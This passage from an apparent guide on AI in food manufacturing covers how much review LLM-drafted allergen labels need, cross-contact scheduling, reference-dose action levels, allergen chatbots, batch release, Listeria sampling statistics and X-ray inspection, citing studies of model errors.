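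In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to fix once it was inside a set. Testing would have saved money if more than 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, so the company was wasting nearly $18 on every set by testing all 60 of its circuits. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25 or spend $500 correcting a mistake later. One transaction in 1,000 was wrong, so checking them all saved money.

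Deming's rule is the same as the formula above if the inspector is perfect (*r* = 1). It also assumes that the maker tests the finished product and that a bad part always makes it fail, so a television with a bad circuit never leaves the factory. That assumption doesn't hold for a pie with a bad label, which is shipped to customers. The cost of a missed allergen is therefore the harm to customers plus the cost of the recall, which is usually far more than the cost of a repair.

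Suppose, using invented figures, that a large manufacturer makes 2,000 label changes a year and uses an LLM to check the allergens. If the model wrongly clears 0.5% of the changes, it makes ten dangerous errors a year. Each review costs £20.

| Review | Labels checked | Errors found on average | Errors left | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10 | £0 |
| A random 5%, by a perfect reviewer | 100 | 0.5 | 9.5 | £2,000 |
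| All, by a reviewer who catches 90% | 2,000 | 9 | 1 | £40,000 |

Reviewing the sample costs £4,000 for each error found, compared with about £4,400 for full review, so its lower total cost comes mostly from finding fewer errors. The sample could also falsely reassure people, since there is a 60% chance that it contains none of the ten errors.

Full review is worthwhile if an undeclared allergen costs more than about £4,400 on average (£20 ÷ (0.005 × 0.9)). An error that leads to a recall or a death could easily cost more than that. If a better model made only one error in 10,000 labels, the break-even cost would rise to about £222,000, which a bad case could still exceed. Reviewing a sales forecast is worth only £2.50 if the forecast has a 5% chance of a £100 mistake and a reviewer would catch half of those mistakes.

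Random sampling is mainly useful for discovering whether a system is getting worse. Even where Deming recommended no inspection, he still wanted the buyer to inspect enough parts to know that the supplier's process was stable. If all cases are equally risky and one is worth reviewing, all of them are. When the risks differ, a business can do better by reviewing the riskier cases than by sampling at random. For example, a blurred scan of a foreign specification deserves a check more than a new font does.

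The rule is less precise than it looks because few factories know *p*, which takes careful testing to establish, or *r*, for which most of the evidence comes from other fields. Whoever applies it must also put a monetary value on a death, as governments do when they decide whether a safer road is worth building.

A bigger problem is that the factory pays for the review while its customers suffer much of the harm, so a factory that counts only its own costs will review too little. A court is also unlikely to excuse a factory for selling an unsafe pie because checking the label was poor value for money. The rule is most useful for deciding which uses of AI need the most attention, and it shouldn't settle close cases.

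### Levels of review

A factory has several options between checking a few outputs and banning AI from a task. The examples in the table are suggestions, not legal requirements.

| Level | What people do | Possible use in the pie factory |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Check a random share of outputs | Sales forecasts, training summaries |
| Exceptions | Check unusual or uncertain outputs and a sample of the rest | Cleaning records, camera images of trays |
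| Every output | Compare each output with its source before anyone uses it | Allergen lists, authenticity results for high-risk ingredients |
| Named decision-maker | Decide each case, using AI only to gather and organise evidence | Batch release, the scope of a recall |
| No AI | Do the task without AI | Any safety task where nobody can trace the output to a reliable source |

The right level of review depends more on the task than on the AI tool. The same LLM may draft a training summary and read an allergen specification, but only its reading of the specification needs a full check.

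Reviewing only exceptions works only if the software flags the labels it may have got wrong. An LLM that overlooks mustard may produce an allergen list without flagging any uncertainty, so the label would never reach a reviewer. Exceptions alone are therefore a poor basis for allergen review.

A reviewer who checks every output starts from the AI's answer and looks for mistakes, while a named decision-maker has to reach a conclusion from the evidence and be able to defend it. For a routine release, the two kinds of review may look much the same on screen, but the decision-maker's should take longer.

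Gaddam oversees food safety and quality for a maker of dietary supplements. She argues in *AI in Food Safety and GMP Systems* (GMP stands for good manufacturing practice) that a human, not AI, should make the final decision on hazard analysis, preventive controls, product release or rejection, the root cause of a problem, supplier approval and the meaning of regulations. This is partly because an AI tool can give different answers to similar requests and may lack context. For instance, a supplier's file can be complete on paper while the ingredient still needs a closer look because of its origin or history of problems.

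Gaddam would also rule out AI wherever nobody can trace the output to reliable source material. Her list makes sense for whole batches and suppliers but would be too strict for single trays on the line, where a wrong rejection wastes one pie.

New Food argues that oversight is meaningful only if reviewers have a set procedure, the right expertise, enough information to question an output, and the power to overrule or suspend the system. A manager who sees only a green tick and an "approve" button doesn't have enough information, so clicking the button for every output isn't really reviewing them. The magazine also recommends a central register of AI systems that lists each one's owner, risk level and approved controls. The level of review for each task could sensibly be recorded there too.

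### Objections to closer review

Review takes time, and recalls are urgent. A factory can avoid much of the delay by letting software block food but not release it. The software could block every batch containing a suspect sauce within seconds, while the person responsible for recalls decides what to recall. If the block is a mistake, the factory loses a few hours. The factory will still need a deputy to make recall decisions on nights and weekends.

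Blocking food first also reduces the legal risk of failing to act on an alert. Stevens thinks American companies face this risk too, and in IFT's article he advises them to treat each alert as a hypothesis, investigate it and document what they find.

Small firms may struggle to arrange review. At £20 a label, a bakery with 30 label changes a year would spend only £600, but it may not have anyone competent to do the work. The FSA Science Council notes that smaller businesses don't all have the expertise or technical capacity to benefit fully from AI, and that essential skills could deteriorate in small organisations. Skipping review may not save much work either, since King has seen businesses create more work for themselves by using AI without validating its outputs. A bakery needs someone who understands allergens whether or not it uses AI. If it can't find a competent reviewer, even a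 consultant, it shouldn't use AI to write its allergen lists, even though that is hard on the business.

Reviewers also get tired. In the example above, they would read 199 correct labels for every wrong one. Bill Marler, a food-safety litigator, told IFT he worries that people will "get lazy" as AI gives the right answer most of the time. If the catch rate fell from 90% to 30%, seven errors would get through instead of one, and the review would still cost £40,000. How far attention falls would have to be measured, but sending reviewers fewer and riskier cases should help. If the first reviewer still caught 90% of errors, a second who caught 90% of the rest would reduce the average number missed from one to 0.1. But two people who trust the same software, or each other, will probably miss many of the same errors.

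The hardest objection to answer is that the human reviewer may be worse than the AI. The FSA Science Council thinks AI could detect some faults more reliably than manual checks and reduce the differences between inspectors. If so, it seems odd to let the reviewer overrule the AI.

However, a reviewer who is no better than the model overall can still help if she catches more of the model's errors than she adds of her own. For example, someone who reads slowly and skips lines may still wonder why a curry sauce apparently contains no mustard. The factory could limit the damage from her mistakes by letting either the reviewer or the software hold a label, but requiring both to clear it. This would cause more false alarms, so it suits allergen lists better than recalls.

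This argument for review may not last, because a sufficiently accurate model would make *p* so small that the rule would favour sampling even for allergens. Models that predict contamination still seem some way from that accuracy. Martin Wiedmann, a professor of food safety at Cornell University, cautions in IFT's article that predictive models aren't yet reliable enough to serve as early warnings by themselves, especially for events that are rare in past data. LLMs that read ingredient lists may reach that accuracy sooner, but a factory would need results from its own specifications before it stopped checking every label.

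## Allergen declarations and cross-contact

Food allergies, intolerances and coeliac disease affect more than two million people in the UK, and severe allergic reactions to food kill up to ten people a year, according to the FSA chair's foreword to *Allergen Guidance* (2024). The Food and Drink Federation (FDF), a trade body for British manufacturers, wrote the guidance mainly for smaller firms. It attributes most recalls to labelling or packaging mistakes and lists four kinds: an allergenic ingredient that the label omits or declares wrongly, food in the wrong pack, a false "free-from" claim, and a missing warning about cross-contact.

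AI can help prevent all four, but it needs different information for each. An LLM that reads specifications can help with the ingredient list, and a camera can detect a wrong packaging sleeve, but neither can show whether staff cleaned the mixer properly after the last batch of quiche.

### Following one changed ingredient

Suppose the supplier of the white sauce base for the cod pie switches to a cheaper spice blend that contains mustard flour. The sauce looks and tastes much the same. The mustard has to be entered in four successive records before the customer can learn about it, and it can be left out of any of them.

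| Record | What should happen | How the mustard can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's specification | The supplier issues a new version and tells the factory | The email goes to somebody who has left |
| Sub-recipe for the white sauce | A technologist adds mustard to the entry for the sauce base | The software updates the price and version number but not the allergens |
| Recipe for the pie | The pie inherits mustard from the sauce | Somebody once typed in the sauce's ingredients by hand, so the two recipes aren't linked |
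| Label | The designer adds mustard in bold and the printer gets the new artwork | The factory uses up its old sleeves |

If the factory also puts the sauce in a lasagne and a vegetable bake, one lost email makes three labels wrong.

The FDF recommends that suppliers agree to report changes like this and periodically reconfirm their ingredients. It also wants each factory to keep a single controlled database of specifications, with a version history, and to use it for every recipe and label. In separate guidance, the FDF asks businesses to decide what they will do when a product's allergens change.

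Software can do much of this work. It can highlight the differences between the old and new specifications and list every product that contains the sauce base. The comparison may be the most useful part, because someone reading the same 12-page document for the fifth time could easily miss one changed line.

### How an LLM can drop the allergen

An LLM can read a specification correctly and still give the wrong answer because the document is out of date. If version 8 of a sauce specification adds mustard but the software retrieves version 7, the model will report that the sauce contains no mustard. Models also aren't good at resisting bad source material. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a general test that included food safety and found that LLMs usually gave unsafe answers after retrieving notes designed to mislead them.

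Participants in the FSA Science Council's workshop wanted a date on every AI risk assessment. The record also needs to include the version of each document the model used, because an assessment made yesterday may be based on a specification from 2023.

A compound ingredient, which has ingredients of its own, may contain an allergen that the new specification doesn't show, for example if the entry says only "spice blend". EU and British rules let a maker list mixed herbs or spices without naming each one if they make up less than 2% of the food, but the maker must still declare any allergen in the mix. An LLM's training data probably includes thousands of labels that end in plain "spices", so it may treat the entry as complete when it should request the blend's ingredients.

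Names and translations can also hide an allergen. Casein comes from milk, tahini is made from sesame, and spelt is a kind of wheat. A German specification would list mustard as *Senf*, which could be unreadable in a blurred scan. In French, *noix* can mean walnuts or nuts in general, but *noix de muscade* is nutmeg, which isn't one of the 14 allergens. LLMs usually handle common words like these well. The risk is greater with rare trade names, abbreviations and poor scans, and a reader can't tell from a model's fluent answer that it was a guess.

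An LLM may also fill a gap with something plausible. If the supplier left the mustard box blank, the model might write "no mustard", because most white sauces don't contain any. But a blank box only means that nobody has answered the question. The software should therefore mark each allergen as present, absent or not stated, and use "absent" only if it can cite where the supplier said so.

The opposite error is to declare an allergen that the food doesn't contain. This is safer, but it leads people to avoid food they could have eaten, and customers may start to ignore real warnings if too many are false.

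### How well software predicts allergens

Before LLMs were in common use, a large test in *Hybrid consistency and plausibility verification of product data* (Schorr, 2021) used a European retailer's records to see whether software could predict a product's allergens from its ingredient list. The purpose was to find errors in online shops, where customers can't read the pack.

About 40,000 products had complete records. Schorr trained separate models for each allergen, such as milk or peanuts, to predict only whether a product contained that allergen. Neural networks did best. Their input was a "bag of words", which records the words in a list but not their order.

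The table shows the results of the best model for four of the allergens, calculated from Schorr's counts for 8,013 products.

| Allergen | Products containing it | Missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 3,450 | 89 | 158 | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Mustard | 996 | 85 | 67 | 91.5% | 98.1% |
| Peanut | 542 | 86 | 46 | 84.1% | 98.4% |
| Lupin | 162 | 45 | 27 | 72.2% | 99.1% |

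Accuracy rises down the table while sensitivity falls. The lupin model missed more than a quarter of the products that contained lupin, yet it was the most accurate of the four because so few products contain lupin. A buyer should therefore ask a software supplier how many products containing each allergen the software missed.

When comparing the models, Schorr weighted a missed allergen three times as heavily as a false alarm. The paper prints the two weights the wrong way round, but its scores fit the intended version. A weight of three is low for a factory. If each false alarm wastes £20 of a reviewer's time, that weight implies that a missed allergen costs only £60.

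Some of the apparent misses may be errors in the retailer's own records, which were used as the answer key. Schorr warns that such data often contain errors.

The models also did better with the full ingredient list than with only the allergenic ingredients, which the retailer had written in capitals. Schorr suggests that combinations of other ingredients gave useful hints. If so, the models were partly recognising the type of product. That works for typical products but could be misleading when one contains an unexpected allergen, such as mustard in a white sauce.

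LLMs have much broader knowledge of food words than these models did, so the error rates don't carry over.

### Adding fixed rules

Once a factory has recorded the allergens in each basic ingredient, it doesn't need AI to work out the list for the pie. If *A*(*x*) is the set of allergens in *x*, then

*A*(pie) = *A*(cod) ∪ *A*(white sauce) ∪ *A*(mash)

where ∪ combines the sets, so that the pie has every allergen that any of its parts has. The same rule gives the set for the white sauce from the sauce base, milk and butter. If the record for the base includes mustard, the pie's list will include it too, every time.

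The weak point is the record for each basic ingredient, which an LLM can help update. It can read the new specification and propose adding mustard to the sauce base. A competent person checks the proposal against the specification and approves it, and ordinary software then updates all three products. If an ingredient's name doesn't match anything in the database, the software should stop until a person has checked it, because otherwise it will treat an unknown ingredient as one without allergens.

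The rule also misses anything staff never enter in a recipe. If a shift manager puts leftover white sauce made with mustard in the next day's soup, the soup will contain mustard but the database won't list it. The FDF advises factories to include this reuse of leftovers, called rework, in their allergen risk analysis.

*Nutrient-Aware Personalized Meal Recommendation Using Structured Food Knowledge and Constraint Verification* (Fu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how often recipe suggestions from several systems obeyed strict exclusions, such as "no nuts", across 50 requests. The results suggest that fixed rules can make a large difference.

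| System | Suggestions that obeyed the exclusions |
|---|---|
| Small LLM answering freely | 32.9% |
| Recipe search with a filter based on fixed rules | 85.0% |
| The same search and filter, plus a final check by an LLM | 98.5% |

In the filtered system, the LLM turned each request into a list of forbidden ingredients. The software then searched a database of 400,000 recipes and discarded any that contained a forbidden ingredient. In the strictest version, an LLM also checked the ingredients and cooking steps of the top five recipes for hidden problems, which increased the response time from about 0.2 seconds to about 3 seconds.

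15% of the suggestions still broke the exclusions after a filter with fixed rules had checked them, probably because the filter could only enforce the list the LLM had given it. It would miss any ingredient that the LLM left out or that a recipe listed under a name the filter didn't recognise. Labelling software has an advantage here because the law already fixes the list of 14 allergens, so the software doesn't need a model to generate it.

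The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the rules. The free-running LLM had 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, and it had to generate its own recipes while the other systems chose from real ones. A large current model would surely do better than 32.9%. Fu and colleagues were also testing their own system. Even its best result isn't good enough for someone with a severe allergy. If everyday requests were as hard as those in the test, a person who asked for one recipe a day would get a forbidden one about every 67 days.

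Neither Schorr's test nor this one shows how well a leading 2026 model reads suppliers' specifications, so a factory still has to test the model on its own documents, including some that changed recently.

### The right label on the wrong food

Even an accurate label is dangerous if it goes on the wrong product. If cod pies are packed in sleeves meant for the vegetable bake, customers won't see a fish warning. The FDF says the causes of such mispacks include similar designs, weak label checks, faulty equipment or software, and failure to clear old packaging from the line between products.

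A barcode scanner can prevent many packaging mix-ups. It reads the code on each sleeve, compares it with the code for the scheduled product, and stops the line if they differ. This is a fixed rule and needs no AI. But the retail barcode may stay the same after a recipe change, so the factory should give every version of the artwork its own code. Otherwise, the scanner could accept old sleeves that don't list mustard.

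A camera with image recognition can also read the printed words and check that the allergens are there and in bold. It can check every pack, which matters because a printer may have joined two designs on one reel of film, and a check at the start of the run would miss the join. Glare, creased film and small print can cause errors. If the camera rejects too many good packs, staff may be tempted to loosen its settings or switch it off.

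Both systems depend on correct information about what the line is making. If an operator selects "vegetable bake" on the screen while cod pies come down the line, the scanner will check for vegetable bake sleeves, find them and pass every pack. A second camera could check the food before the sleeve goes on, but two pies topped with mashed potato look almost identical. It is more reliable to scan the batch code on the trolley of filled trays and have the software select the sleeve from that.

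### "Free-from" claims

People with allergies rely on "free-from" claims to choose food, so the FDF treats a false claim as a high risk. An LLM might draft a "milk-free" claim for a pack or website after reading the recipe, but the recipe can only show that nobody added milk on purpose. The maker also needs evidence that milk did not get into the food at its suppliers or on its own production lines. The FDF recommends regular tests of product samples.

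The word "vegan" is especially easy to mistake for an allergen claim. A vegan chocolate bar has no milk in its recipe but may be made on the same line as milk chocolate. The FDF has separate guidance to correct the belief that vegan food is automatically safe for people with allergies. Much online writing repeats this mistake, so an LLM could easily change "vegan" to "dairy-free" when writing a product description.

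A business may legally label food "gluten-free" only if the food contains no more than 20 mg of gluten per kilogram, so the claim depends on a measurement that a language model cannot make. A simple safeguard for all "free-from" claims is to block phrases such as "dairy-free" and "nut-free" in AI-written text unless the product record contains a current approval. The block should cover websites as well as packs, since an old product page can stay online long after the recipe has changed.

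### Why an ingredient list can't reveal cross-contact

Two factories can make cod pie from the same recipe, but egg cross-contact may be a problem at only one of them, for example because it also makes quiche on the same line.

Judging the risk of cross-contact requires knowing what else the factory makes, in what order, on which equipment, and how well it cleans between products. It also requires the same information about suppliers' factories, which is why the FDF recommends sending suppliers questionnaires about cross-contact. An ingredient list doesn't include this information. If an LLM is given only that list and asked for a risk assessment, it may describe a typical pie factory, which may convince a reader who has never seen the actual one.

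AI can be useful when it has the factory's own records. For example, scheduling software can work out which allergens might carry over into a product by taking those in everything made on the line since the last effective clean and removing those already in the product. If the line makes quiche (egg, milk and wheat) and then cod pie (fish, milk, wheat and mustard), egg might carry over into the pie. If it makes the pie first, fish and mustard might carry over into the quiche. Neither order is safe without a clean in between, but the software could schedule a cheese flan (milk and wheat) before the quiche, because the flan has no allergen that the quiche lacks.

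On the day of production, a machine may break down, a supervisor may swap two runs, or somebody may use the wrong scoop. Software that reads the planned schedule will miss these events unless staff record them. A cleaning record can also be complete even if the cleaning was poor. The FDF therefore wants factories to validate their cleaning methods and then keep checking that the methods remove the allergen.

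### From a reference dose to an action level

If a factory can't remove an allergen completely, it has to decide whether the remaining amount justifies a "may contain" warning. One approach starts with a reference dose, measured in milligrams of protein from the allergenic food. In 2021, experts convened by the FAO and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended doses for the main allergens. They based each dose on the amount expected to cause visible symptoms, such as hives or vomiting, in about 5% of people with the allergy.

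Dividing the dose by the amount of food somebody eats at one sitting gives an action level, the concentration above which the factory should act:

action level (mg/kg) = reference dose (mg) ÷ portion (kg)

The reference dose for egg is 2 mg of protein. If one person eats a whole 400 g pie, the action level is 2 mg ÷ 0.4 kg = 5 mg/kg. If they eat a 50 g pot of dip instead, the action level is 40 mg/kg, eight times as high.

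| Allergen | FAO/WHO reference dose (mg of protein) | Action level for a 400 g pie (mg/kg) | Action level for a 50 g dip (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cashew | 1 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Egg | 2 | 5 | 40 |
| Hazelnut | 3 | 7.5 | 60 |
| Shrimp | 200 | 500 | 4,000 |

Suppose a laboratory finds 8 mg of egg protein per kilogram in the first pies after a quiche run. A whole pie would contain 3.2 mg, which is above the reference dose, so the factory should improve its cleaning or add a warning. If the laboratory had reported 8 mg/kg of dried egg instead, which is only about half protein, the pie would contain roughly 1.6 mg of egg protein, which is below the dose.

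An LLM could confuse these two units or use an old reference dose. In 2019, VITAL, an Australian industry scheme, used 0.2 mg for egg, a tenth of the FAO/WHO figure. The model might also take the portion size from a pack labelled "serves two", although many people eat the whole pie. The division should be done in a spreadsheet or other fixed software, and a competent person should check the inputs.

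Even when the numbers are right, the method assumes that the allergen is evenly mixed through the food, which is reasonable for milk in a sauce but not for fragments of nut. A 10 mg crumb of peanut contains about 2.5 mg of protein, more than the 2 mg reference dose for peanut, and the sample sent to the laboratory may not have contained one. A result below the action level doesn't prove that the food is safe for everyone with the allergy, and it can't support a "free-from" claim.

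### Chatbots and menus

Some people will ask a chatbot what they can eat, whether or not a food business provides one. A general chatbot answers from its training or what it finds online, and may have no information about the particular product or restaurant. In a 2023 study, Niszczota and a colleague asked ChatGPT to write 56 diets for people with food allergies. *Large language models in clinical nutrition* (Belkhouribchia and Pen, 2025) summarises the result: ChatGPT excluded the allergens in most cases but made some critical errors. Models have changed a great deal since then, so the study doesn't show how current ones perform.

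The same is true of a larger test, which concerned skin allergies rather than food. In *Using a Large Language Model Chatbot for Allergen Avoidance Counseling*, Phadungsaksawasdi, Kamolphasukchuen and Tresukosol (2026) asked GPT-4 for 2,250 recommendations, covering 30 allergens, of cosmetics, medicines, household goods and other products for people with contact allergies. Dermatologists then checked the ingredients of the recommended products. The test ran between September 2023 and January 2024.

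GPT-4 named no specific product in 188 cases, and the dermatologists couldn't find the ingredients in 195 more. Among the products they could check, about one in 22 was unsuitable. Forty contained the allergen (1.8% of all recommendations), and another 45 contained something that can trigger the same reaction.

The errors were also concentrated where they mattered most. People allergic to para-phenylenediamine, a common ingredient of hair dye, need to avoid it mainly in hair dye, and 9 of the 15 hair dyes that GPT-4 recommended to them contained it. A food chatbot could similarly do well on average because most foods contain no sesame, but still miss the sesame in hummus. Tests of food chatbots should therefore include plenty of foods that usually contain the allergen.

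GPT-4 did best with the simplest question, when 85% of the products it suggested were suitable, compared with about 76% for two longer versions that described a patient or told the model to act as a dermatologist. The versions differed in several ways, so length may not explain the difference. The difference still means that a test with one wording may not predict how a chatbot will answer real customers.

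Newer models still pose this kind of risk. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists invented dietary advice among the dangers specific to LLMs.

A restaurant's own chatbot can be safer because the restaurant knows what goes into each dish and how it is cooked. In 2025 the FSA advised restaurants and cafés to give allergen information in writing and to back it up with a conversation. A chatbot could provide the written part if it looks up each dish in a table that the kitchen keeps up to date. It shouldn't work out the allergens from the menu, because "pesto" may contain pine nuts in one kitchen and cashews in another, and chips with no gluten in their ingredients may share a fryer with battered fish.

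The chatbot also has to check what the customer means. Someone who says "nuts" may mean tree nuts, peanuts or both, and the law lists the two as separate allergens. If the table has no entry for a dish, or the chef has substituted an ingredient that day, the chatbot should tell the customer to speak to the staff.

If an error by a chatbot or labelling model hurt somebody, the public might never learn that AI was involved. The FSA's alerts usually give the product and the undeclared allergen but not the cause of the mistake, so recall figures can't show whether AI has made allergen labels better or worse.

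### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who sees only the model's list of allergens can check whether it looks reasonable, but a white sauce without mustard looks perfectly reasonable. To find the error, she needs the evidence behind the list. Before she approves the label for the cod pie, the screen should show her:

- the supplier's original specification, with its version and date, beside the model's reading of it
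- every change since the last approved version
- the full recipe, with each compound ingredient broken down into its parts
- an answer for each of the 14 allergens (present, absent or not stated) and the line of the document that supports it
- any ingredient that the software couldn't match to the database
- the latest cross-contact assessment for the line and for the supplier
- the final artwork, and a list of the other products that use the same ingredient

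The reviewer should read the specification before looking at the model's answer, since people tend to accept an answer a machine has already given them. If the document is in a foreign language, the reviewer needs to be able to read that language or have a translation from a source other than the model, because a model that misread *Senf* (German for mustard) will probably leave mustard out of its translation as well.

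Running the model twice is an easy extra check, because if the two lists differ, at least one of them is wrong. Matching lists still need review, since both may contain the same mistake.

If the specification doesn't state whether the spice blend contains mustard, she should hold the label until the supplier answers in writing, even if the printer is waiting.

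## Releasing a batch for sale

Suppose the factory made 6,000 cod pies on Tuesday, all with the right label. On Wednesday the quality manager opens the batch file to decide whether the pies can go on sale.

| Part of the file | What she checks | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| Process records | A complete log of every controlled step | The oven log has a 12-minute gap |
| Critical limits | Every reading meets the limit, here 70°C for two minutes at the centre | All the readings that exist meet it |
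| Laboratory results | The right test on the right batch | The *Listeria* result is due on Thursday |
| Inspection results | How many trays the X-ray machine rejected, and why | 31 rejects, three times the usual number |
| Open deviations | Departures from the plan that nobody has resolved | A handwritten note that the white sauce cooled too slowly |
| Sign-off | A name, a date and a decision | Blank |

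No reading breaches a limit, so a program that looks only for breaches would pass the batch. The manager shouldn't, at least not yet.

The oven handles about 1,500 pies an hour, so roughly 300 went through during the gap. The oven probably worked normally, but she needs evidence of that, perhaps from a second probe. If there is none and the factory can identify those 300 pies, it can discard them and keep the rest.

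A model could estimate the missing temperatures. Tushar and Mostafa (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in poultry processing*, a review of research on poultry plants, describe one that estimates the internal temperature of cooked chicken from infrared images and the product's shape. Its average error was 1.54°C. That sounds small, but bacteria die much more slowly at slightly lower temperatures. By a common rule for *Listeria*, the time needed at a temperature of *T* °C is

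2 minutes × 10^((70 − *T*) ÷ 7.5)

If the model estimated the centre of a pie at 70°C when it was really 68.5°C, the pie would have needed about 3.2 minutes instead of two. The estimate might help the manager find pies that need checking, but it can't replace the readings.

The 31 rejected trays could mean a machine is shedding metal, or only that somebody changed the X-ray settings, so a person has to open them and check.

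The note about the sauce may be the most serious item. Spores of *Bacillus cereus* can survive boiling and grow if the sauce cools slowly. Some strains produce cereulide, the toxin behind the infant formula recall of January 2026. Baking the pie won't destroy cereulide, and the *Listeria* test can't detect it.

A deviation stays open until a competent person has decided what to do with the food and recorded why. The manager can then release the batch, reject some or all of it, or keep it on hold.

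AI can help with much of this work, but each use has its own way of letting a bad batch through.

| AI use | Inputs | Output | Threshold | Dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination prediction | Swab results, temperatures, cleaning and supplier records | A risk score | The score that triggers a hold or more tests | A sensor fails and the software treats the blank as normal |
| X-ray and camera inspection | An image of each tray | Pass or reject | The confidence needed to reject a tray | The defect is unlike any in the training images |
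| Batch-record summary | Logs, forms and notes | A page of text | What counts as important enough to mention | The summary omits an open deviation |
| Drafting a safety plan | Recipe, process description and guidance | Hazards, controls and limits | The risk score above which a hazard needs a control | The plan omits a hazard, so nobody monitors it |

### Holding the batch for a test result

To hold a batch, the factory keeps it in a marked part of the cold store and blocks its code from dispatch. If the laboratory then finds *Listeria*, no recall is needed because the batch hasn't left the factory. But waiting uses up shelf life, so faster screening appeals to makers of chilled food.

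The hold on a batch should start automatically and end only when a named person ends it. Otherwise a missing result can be mistaken for a negative one. If the sample never reached the laboratory, a screen that lists only positive results will be empty, just as it would be after a clean test.

If a batch tests positive and the bacteria came from the production line, everything the line has made since its last thorough clean may carry them. A careful factory therefore holds all of that food, including batches it didn't sample.

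Release software also needs the right limit for each market, because a batch that passes in one could fail in another. According to *Predictive Model for Listeria monocytogenes in RTE Meats* (2024), the USDA has a "zero tolerance" policy for *Listeria* in a 25 g sample of ready-to-eat food, while EU law allows fewer than 100 bacteria per gram at the time it is eaten. The EU limit has conditions, and some foods have to meet a stricter one.

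### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Suppose 1% of the pies carry *Listeria* and the laboratory tests 60 pies chosen at random. Each has a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance of finding at least one contaminated pie is

1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 45%

The laboratory would miss the bacteria more often than it would find them, even though about 60 pies in the batch carry them. For a 95% chance of finding them, it would have to test about 299 pies, or 5% of the day's production.

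| Share of pies contaminated | Chance that 5 samples find it | Chance that 60 samples find it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 6% | 2,995 |

A rate of 1% is plausible. The same 2024 study cites EU figures showing that 1.3% of poultry meat products and 3.5% to 5.4% of fish products contained *Listeria*, although these are rates across many products, not within one batch.

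The calculation also assumes a perfect test. If the laboratory misses one contaminated sample in ten, the 45% chance of finding contamination falls to 42%. Poor sampling can reduce it much further, to zero if all 60 pies come from the first trolley and the contamination began after lunch.

How much a clean result should reassure the manager depends on how likely contamination was to begin with. Let *p* be the chance, before the test, that 1% of the pies are contaminated, and suppose that otherwise none are. After 60 clean results, the chance becomes

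0.547*p* ÷ (0.547*p* + 1 − *p*)

where 0.547 is 0.99^60. If *p* was 5%, it falls to 2.8%. If it was 30%, it falls only to 19%, and few people would want to sell that batch.

### Predicting contamination from plant data

A prediction can help estimate *p*. Factories already swab the building for early signs of contamination. They usually divide it into four zones, from surfaces that touch food (zone 1) to places such as corridors (zone 4). *Listeria monocytogenes and Listeriosis* (2025) explains that *Listeria* in zones 3 and 4 can show where the bacteria are settling before they reach the product. A model can combine these swabs with temperatures, cleaning records and suppliers' results, and might show, for example, that positive swabs tend to follow drain repairs.

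Some predictions are about growth. In the 1980s, Ratkowsky and colleagues found that the square root of a bacterium's growth rate rises roughly in a straight line with temperature:

√(growth rate) = *b*(*T* − *T*min)

Here *b* is a constant for the bacterium and *T*min is the temperature at which growth stops. If *T*min is −1.5°C, *Listeria* grows about three times as fast at 8°C as at 4°C, because (9.5 ÷ 5.5)² is about 3. Businesses can use growth models to simulate events such as a power failure during transport, according to *A Machine Learning Approach to Predict Listeria monocytogenes Growth*. The quality manager could use one to judge whether pies that spent a night at 8°C should keep their full shelf life.

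Predicting whether the bacteria are there at all is harder. Tushar and Mostafa cite a model that used farm and processing data to predict *Salmonella* in samples from pasture-raised poultry. Given one contaminated and one clean sample, the model would score the contaminated one higher at least 83% of the time. That could help a plant decide where to swab, but it is a poor basis for release because the clean sample could score higher about one time in six.

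A model built for one site may also work less well at another. Tushar and Mostafa describe a study of three chicken plants in which both the pattern of contamination and the effect of treatments against it differed between plants. *Intelligent systemic microbial monitoring method for fresh food supply chain safety* notes that models of faecal contamination in irrigation ponds can also perform worse when researchers apply them to other places or periods.

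The factory has to choose the score at which it holds a batch. A lower threshold catches more contaminated batches but leaves more good pies ageing in the cold store. Since a missed pathogen usually does far more harm than a delay, the threshold should be fairly low, and a production manager who is short of stock shouldn't be able to raise it.

Missing data can let an unsafe batch pass, whatever threshold is set. Many models need a value for every input, so the software may fill a blank with the average. If a chiller and its sensor lose power together, the model could receive a normal temperature for the hours when the chiller was off. The software should hold the batch until someone has explained the gap.

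Even with complete data, a low risk score means only that similar batches were rarely contaminated in the past. The records may not include any batches made under this week's conditions, such as a new supplier or a leaking roof. Predicted bacterial counts can also be very imprecise. Tushar and Mostafa report that one image-based model of bacteria on chicken had a typical error of 1.25 log units on new batches, or about 18-fold. With an error that large, a prediction of 50 *Listeria* per gram could mean an actual count of 3 or nearly 900, which could be below or above the EU limit of 100.

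A high score is therefore a good reason to hold a batch or test more of it. A low score might justify moving some extra tests to another line, but not skipping tests the safety plan requires. Tushar and Mostafa likewise think current AI should support decisions and shouldn't set critical limits or decide what happens to a product.

### X-ray and camera inspection

Testing 60 pies out of 6,000 would almost certainly miss a single shard of plastic. X-ray machines and cameras are more likely to find it because they can inspect every tray.

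An X-ray machine measures how much radiation passes through food. Metal, glass and stone absorb more of it than fish or potato, so they show up as dark spots. Simple software rejects anything darker than a set level, while an AI model learns from labelled images to distinguish a stone from a harmless fold in the tray. Neither works well when the object barely shows up in the image. According to *Deep Learning Model Compression and Hardware Acceleration for High-Performance Foreign Material Detection* (2025), this is why X-ray inspection has difficulty detecting plastic and rubber.

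Poor contrast can also make a good model much worse, though the evidence comes from industrial X-rays rather than food. *Application of Object Detection Algorithms in Non-Destructive Testing of Pressure Equipment* (2024) describes a model that outlined defects with an overlap score of 0.96 out of 1 on images like those in its training set. On images with lower contrast, the score fell to 0.59. A thicker layer of mash might cause a similar problem, so the factory should test for it.

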